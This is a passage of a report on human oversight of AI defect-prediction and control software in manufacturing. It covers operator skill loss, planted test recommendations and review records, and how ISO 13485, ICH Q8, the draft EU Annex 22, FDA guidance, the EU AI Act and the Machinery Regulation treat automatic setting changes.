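The first experiment also tested the students after the aids were removed. Their diagnoses were no worse than before. The groups that had carried out the repairs themselves had become better at controlling the system by hand, while the group whose software did the repairs had become slightly worse. This decline was in the skill that group had stopped practising, as Bainbridge would predict.

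The students used the aids for about two hours, so the experiment probably underestimates the decline over years of use. It can't show whether diagnostic skill, which is closer to what a defect model replaces, would eventually decline too.

Newer work on factories raises the same concern. In *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) draw on two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology suppliers. They warn that workers who depend on AI for quality control may gradually lose the ability to question its decisions and diagnose problems. They cite a 2023 case study of skill erosion, but their own paper proposes design principles and includes no before-and-after test of workers' skills.

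Every six months, a manufacturer could test whether operators are losing skill by having them diagnose 20 past faults without the software and comparing the results with their earlier ones. New operators would need a separate comparison, because they have less skill to lose but may learn less when they use the software.

### Keeping operators attentive and skilled

Planting test cases means occasionally showing the operator a recommendation that engineers know is wrong, while blocking the software from carrying it out. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues supports showing people a failure early, which a factory could easily do in training, but it didn't test planting failures month after month. Bainbridge warns against artificially increasing the computer's failures because operators would stop trusting it. At one planted case a week, though, only about one in every 2,500 recommendations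 shown to an operator with four moulding machines would be a planted one, which should do little damage to trust.

Planted cases also let a factory estimate what share of bad changes operators stop, which it can't do from ordinary records. In the earlier example of rare but costly temperature changes, review paid for itself only if that share was at least 23%. If operators caught 10 of 20 planted cases, the factory could be fairly confident that the true share was between 27% and 73%, and therefore high enough. If the planted cases are easier to spot than real mistakes, the estimate will be too high.

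Asking for the operator's view first prevents the recommendation from shaping it. Laboratory tests of this approach have had mixed results. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* reports that an aid could reduce the harm done by time pressure, but only if its advice came after the person's own assessment. Even so, people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

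The method also takes time. If forming a view takes a minute, doing so for every alert would take 16 minutes an hour on each moulding machine. Asking for a view before a randomly chosen tenth of the alerts would take less than two minutes an hour and would still show how often operators abandon a correct view when they see the recommendation. The vending-machine company and the spare-parts chain collected people's views more efficiently, by asking for forecasts that the software then used. Operators could similarly report a new delivery or a worn mould at the start of a shift.

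Recording reasons for overrides can show engineers what the model lacks. Oppermann and colleagues propose displaying workers' corrections on a timeline to reveal patterns, but they haven't tested the idea. The Alibaba experiment shows that override data can improve software, but it used packers' actions, not their stated reasons. A form that appears only after an override could discourage overrides by making acceptance easier. It would be fairer to also ask for a reason after a random sample of acceptances, and to offer a few short answers such as "new material", "recent maintenance" and "no time to check".

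As a remedy, Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. The experiment by Manzey and colleagues gives this some indirect support, since students who kept carrying out the repairs kept improving, but it didn't test occasional practice. If automatic changes gain the moulding line 38 euros an hour, switching them off for half an hour costs 19 euros a shift. Engineers already need to switch the software off at random times to measure whether it still prevents defects, so operators could use the same periods to practise.

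## What laws, standards and customers require

Most legal and customer rules require a company to test and approve a range of settings, and the method for choosing among them, before it sells the product. The company needs new approval to go outside that range, but often not to change settings within it. Some manufacturers use a model only to advise operators because they believe a law or a customer requires a person to approve every change of setting.

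### How a process gets approved

Makers of medical devices follow ISO 13485, an international quality standard that requires them to validate any process whose results they can't or don't check later. Testing whether a sterile package is properly sealed, for example, can destroy the seal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built the standard into its own rules in February 2026. To validate a process, engineers usually confirm that the machine is correctly installed, run it at the limits of the proposed settings, and then show that it repeatedly makes good products in normal production.

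A medicine maker describes its manufacturing process in its application to sell the product. US rules sort later changes to the process by risk. The FDA must approve a major change before the company distributes medicine made with it, while the company can describe a minor one in its next annual report.

Aircraft-part makers generally work to AS9100, the industry's quality standard. They validate processes such as welding and heat treatment, and check an early production part against every design requirement. If a later process change could affect the part's fit, form or function, they repeat the relevant checks. For critical parts, a customer may "freeze" the process, and the maker then needs the customer's agreement to change any listed setting.

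In the car industry, a supplier sends the customer sample parts, measurements and a control plan before production starts. The control plan lists what the supplier will monitor, the permitted limits, and what staff must do when a result falls outside them. The supplier must also tell the customer about planned changes to the process.

Customers can be stricter than the law. A supplier that wants to adjust a setting automatically needs to know whether its customer approved a single value or a range, and whether the approved plan assigns adjustments to an operator.

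### A barrel temperature approved between two limits

Suppose the moulding line makes a medical part, and the company wants to validate barrel temperatures from 225 to 240 °C. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of parts are defective at 240 °C, it would need 299 consecutive defect-free parts, or about 75 minutes of production. It would need another 299 at 225 °C. At its usual defect rate of 2%, the line would have about one chance in 400 of passing each test, so the company would have to improve the process first.

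Once the range is approved, different changes need different kinds of approval:

| Proposed change | Covered by the approval? | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| An operator raises the barrel from 230 to 235 °C | Yes, if the procedure lets operators adjust it | The operator records the change |
| Software makes the same change | The temperature is covered, but the new method may not be | The company validates the software once |
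| Software raises the temperature and lowers the holding pressure | Only if the tests covered such combinations | Engineers test the combinations or justify them from other data |
| Anyone raises the barrel to 243 °C | No | The company validates a wider range and gets any approval that a regulator or customer requires |

For medicines, the international guideline ICH Q8 similarly distinguishes between working inside and outside a design space. A design space is the set of combinations of settings and material properties that a company has shown to give acceptable quality and a regulator has approved. According to the guideline, "Working within the design space is not considered as a change." Moving outside it is a change and normally requires the regulator's approval.

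ICH Q8 distinguishes a design space from a proven acceptable range, which covers changes to one setting while the others stay constant. The distinction matters when a model adjusts several settings together. The number of combinations of extreme values rises from four for two settings to 1,024 for ten. Testing 299 parts at each combination for ten settings would take the moulding line about 53 days, so engineers use planned experiments that need far fewer combinations, or let the model adjust only two or three settings.

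The software's limits should also be narrower than the approved range of 225 to 240 °C. If the barrel temperature swings by 2 °C either side of its setting, a setting near either end of the range will sometimes take the barrel outside it. Limiting the software to settings between 227 and 238 °C would prevent this.

Sumitomo's managers expect medical manufacturers to resist automatic changes. The cost of validating the software is a good reason to resist them, especially if each retrained version needs new tests. But that is the cost of approving the controller, and it doesn't mean an operator has to approve each temperature setting.

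### Annex 22 and models that keep learning

The EU has drafted specific rules on AI in medicine production as Annex 22 to its good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. The European Commission and an international network of medicine inspectorates consulted on the draft from July to October 2025 and received about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final version by the end of 2026, but the annex was still a draft on 4 November, according to *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a Pharmaceutical Online column by compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari.

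The draft covers models that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, which would almost certainly include a model that changes validated settings. In these critical uses, it permits only static models, which don't learn while in use, and their output must be deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same result. A defect model that forecasts a 20% risk is deterministic if the same readings always produce 20%.

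Self-updating software like SK hynix's virtual metrology would therefore not be permitted for critical decisions in medicine production. A medicine maker could instead retrain a model separately, test the new version and install it. This is slower, and the old version may become less accurate in the meantime, but engineers know which model made each decision and how well it performed in tests.

The restriction may be dropped. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the EMA is reassessing the exclusion of adaptive and probabilistic models, and the agency scheduled a workshop on the annex for 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*, many consultation respondents wanted rules based on what a model is used for rather than outright bans on particular technologies.

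The draft lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the decision with the model's help. The company must then describe that person's responsibility, train them, and monitor how consistently they perform, as it would for any manual process. It must also keep records. The draft has no general requirement that a person approve every output, but the company may have to review every output if the use is more critical or the model has been tested less thoroughly.

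This is a more demanding view of human review than many companies take. Under it, a company that adds an approval button to avoid testing its model would have to test whether the operator reviews consistently. Pharmaceutical Online points out that most teams have much more practice at testing software than at showing this.

Another clause requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If inspectors find 80% of defective parts, the model has to find at least 80%. A company can't apply this test until it has measured what share of defective parts its inspectors find, which many factories have probably never done. The draft also suggests marking low-confidence results as "undecided", so that they go to a person and the software handles the rest.

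### The FDA's position

US rules allow automated equipment to perform a significant step in making a medicine, but the batch record has to identify the person who checked that step. The company's quality unit must also review the production records before it releases a batch. In the EU, a specially qualified person has to certify each batch. These laws require human decisions, but people can make them after software has adjusted the production settings many times.

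The FDA has mostly addressed AI through guidance, which doesn't bind companies. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI that supports regulatory decisions about medicines, including their manufacture. The agency proposed judging a model's risk by how much the model influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. By this reasoning, a model that predicts defects needs less evidence if its forecast is one of several checks than if it acts alone.

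In another draft from the same month, about sampling and testing during production, the FDA advises companies to combine a process model with tests of the material or monitoring of the process, rather than rely on the model alone. This is partly because the model's assumptions may stop being true when something unexpected happens. An automatic controller could meet this recommendation, but if the Austrian moulding cell made medicines, removing its measuring stations, as the researchers suggested, would be hard to reconcile with it. Companies should check whether the FDA has since finalised or replaced these drafts.

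The FDA finalised guidance on software used in medical device production in September 2025. It generally treats software as high-risk if it corrects settings based on automatic feedback without human awareness or review, and as lower-risk if it only collects data for monitoring. High-risk software needs more thorough testing, but the guidance doesn't prohibit automatic correction.

The FDA's AI policy is still developing. In June 2026, FDA and EMA officials said international collaboration was increasingly influencing their AI policies, according to *DIA*, a conference report from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS.

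### When the EU AI Act would cover a quality model

Most general manufacturers face no equivalent of medicine regulation, so they are more likely to worry about the EU's AI Act. The Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extensive duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a product, such as a machine, is high-risk if it is a safety component and EU product law requires an independent body to assess the product. An AI system that is itself a regulated product can also be high-risk.

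*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. An AI system isn't a safety component if companies use it solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, performance optimisation or automation, among other purposes. But it is one if its failure would endanger health and safety.

A model that only predicts warped parts will usually fall outside the high-risk category, because a wrong forecast leads to scrap or a complaint, not an injury. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explicitly exclude purely financial loss from endangerment. The guidelines are not binding and date from May 2026, before the amendment, but the amended law takes the same approach to quality control.

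Giving a model write access to the controls does not by itself remove the exemption, which covers automation as well as quality control. The exemption depends on what the machine could do if the model failed. The European Commission gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. Although the AI is meant to save energy, it is a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

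On the moulding line, the model could count as a safety component if a wrong temperature setting could injure someone, for example by overheating the plastic until it gives off dangerous fumes. If separate equipment reliably cuts the heating before that happens, the model probably isn't a safety component. Moving the model to a remote server wouldn't change its classification, because the draft guidelines also cover add-ons and remote services.

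A model that checks brake parts is a harder case, because if it passes a cracked part, someone could be hurt in a car months later. The Commission's examples, such as a lift door that closes on a passenger, involve danger from the product that contains the AI. They leave open whether danger from a product that the machine makes would also count.

The Act separately lists certain uses of AI as high-risk, including monitoring and evaluating workers' performance. Engineers can study a log of operators' overrides to improve a defect model, but if the company used AI on the same log to rank operators by how often they reject recommendations, the ranking system could be high-risk even though the defect model is not.

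### What human oversight means in the Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automatic output. The oversight must suit the risk, the setting and how independently the system acts.

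These requirements do not create a general duty for a person to approve each decision in advance. The Act requires two people to confirm a result only for certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. A high-risk controller that acts automatically under a person's supervision could therefore comply, provided that person has the time, knowledge and authority to intervene. An approval button might not be enough if the operator cannot judge the decisions they are approving.

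The July 2026 amendment left Article 14 alone but changed when and how the high-risk duties apply:

| Rule | Original date | Date as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act duties for listed uses, such as evaluating workers | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act duties for safety components of regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| New AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation | None | By 2 August 2028 |

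The amendment removed high-risk AI in machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements, so Article 14 will not apply to it directly. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect those of the AI Act, including human oversight. Manufacturers won't know the exact wording until the Commission adopts these requirements.

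### What the Machinery Regulation adds

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It covers the safety of machines, not the quality of what they make, so a moulding machine that produces warped parts can still comply if it endangers no one.

The regulation adds requirements for machines that learn or act with some independence. Their control systems must not make them act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. When software performs a safety function, the machine must record data about its safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. A log of interventions and of new versions of safety software must also remain available for five years after each upload.

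A factory that adds automatic control to an existing machine should also check the rules on substantial modification. The factory can take on the manufacturer's legal duties if it makes a change the original manufacturer didn't plan, the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine then needs significant new protection. Letting software move a robot arm into a new area could meet these conditions, but adding a screen that shows risk forecasts is very unlikely to.

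The regulation also lists types of machine that need stricter assessment, including plastics-moulding machines that people load or unload by hand. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, such a machine would meet the AI Act's assessment condition even if its maker can avoid an outside assessment by following recognised standards. The AI would still have to be a safety component to be high-risk.

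### Official advice on write access

Security agencies advise more caution about automatic control than these laws require. In December 2025, nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI in industrial control systems. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, led the work with its Australian counterpart. The guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), advises operators of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI "without a human in the loop". It is voluntary and does not advise a ban on such control.

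The agencies' main reason is that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI does change the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or points where a person must step in. They also advise companies to set performance levels below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. These measures suit both moulding lines and power stations, although mistakes on a moulding line usually have much smaller consequences.

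CISA recommends sending data out of the control network to the AI system without giving that system persistent access back into the network. In its example of good monitoring, an AI system that predicts maintenance needs has read-only access. An advisory defect model can work within these limits, but a closed-loop controller needs some path back into the network, for example through NAMUR's procedure for checking requests.

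The guidance also recommends logging AI decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines. On a line where software and operators can both change the barrel temperature, an investigator could mistake an automatic change for a human decision if the software used the operator's account.

The agencies cite both safety and delays in data transmission as reasons to keep a person in the loop, but waiting for a person adds to the delay. Their advice makes sense if the AI is too slow or unreliable to control the process directly, and less sense for a fast, well-tested correction inside narrow limits.

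### Does a signature show that someone checked?

The FDA's rules on electronic signatures require a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. This information helps establish who took responsibility, but it doesn't show whether the signer looked at the evidence or could have recognised a mistake.

Bhandari's column in Pharmaceutical Online describes a case in which people reviewed the AI's output but still missed a problem. A European medicine maker used AI to classify the risk of deviations (departures from its approved procedures). The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. When the company later grouped the results by site, it found that the software had never rated a deviation at one packaging site as high-risk.

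The software was trained on data from a site that makes sterile products. It gave a low or medium rating when words such as "sterile" were missing, even for some packaging deviations that should have been rated high-risk. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the software at a site it wasn't trained on.

This is one consultant's account of an unnamed client, but the statistical point is sound. Suppose one deviation in five is normally high-risk. A single lower rating would not surprise a reviewer, but the chance of finding no high-risk case in 30 deviations is only about one in 800. A defect model could fail in the same way by never warning about one mould, and an operator who sees only the warnings would have nothing to reject.

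A company that wants to show that its approvals involve real review needs more than signatures:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The readings and model version on the screen at the time | Whether the reviewer had the information needed to spot a mistake |
| The time between opening a proposal and signing it | Whether there was time to read it |
| Responses to planted wrong proposals | What share of bad changes the reviewer stops |
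| Results after rejected proposals, including some tried under supervision | Whether rejections improve quality |
| Decisions grouped by mould, material and site | Whether the model makes consistent mistakes that look plausible one at a time |

The time record can show that a reviewer signed after two seconds, but a longer time doesn't prove that the reviewer thought about the decision. A log of the screens the reviewer opened doesn't prove it either, as the experiment by Manzey and colleagues showed. Reviewers' responses to planted mistakes are better evidence.

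Signatures also take time that a company could spend on other checks. At about 16 proposals an hour, the moulding line would need more than 11,000 signatures in a month of round-the-clock production, which would take about 62 hours at 20 seconds each. An engineer could spend a few of those hours looking for patterns across the whole month, which is how the medicine maker found its mistake. But a monthly review comes too late to stop a single bad temperature change, so the company would still need tight limits on the software or a reviewer it has tested.
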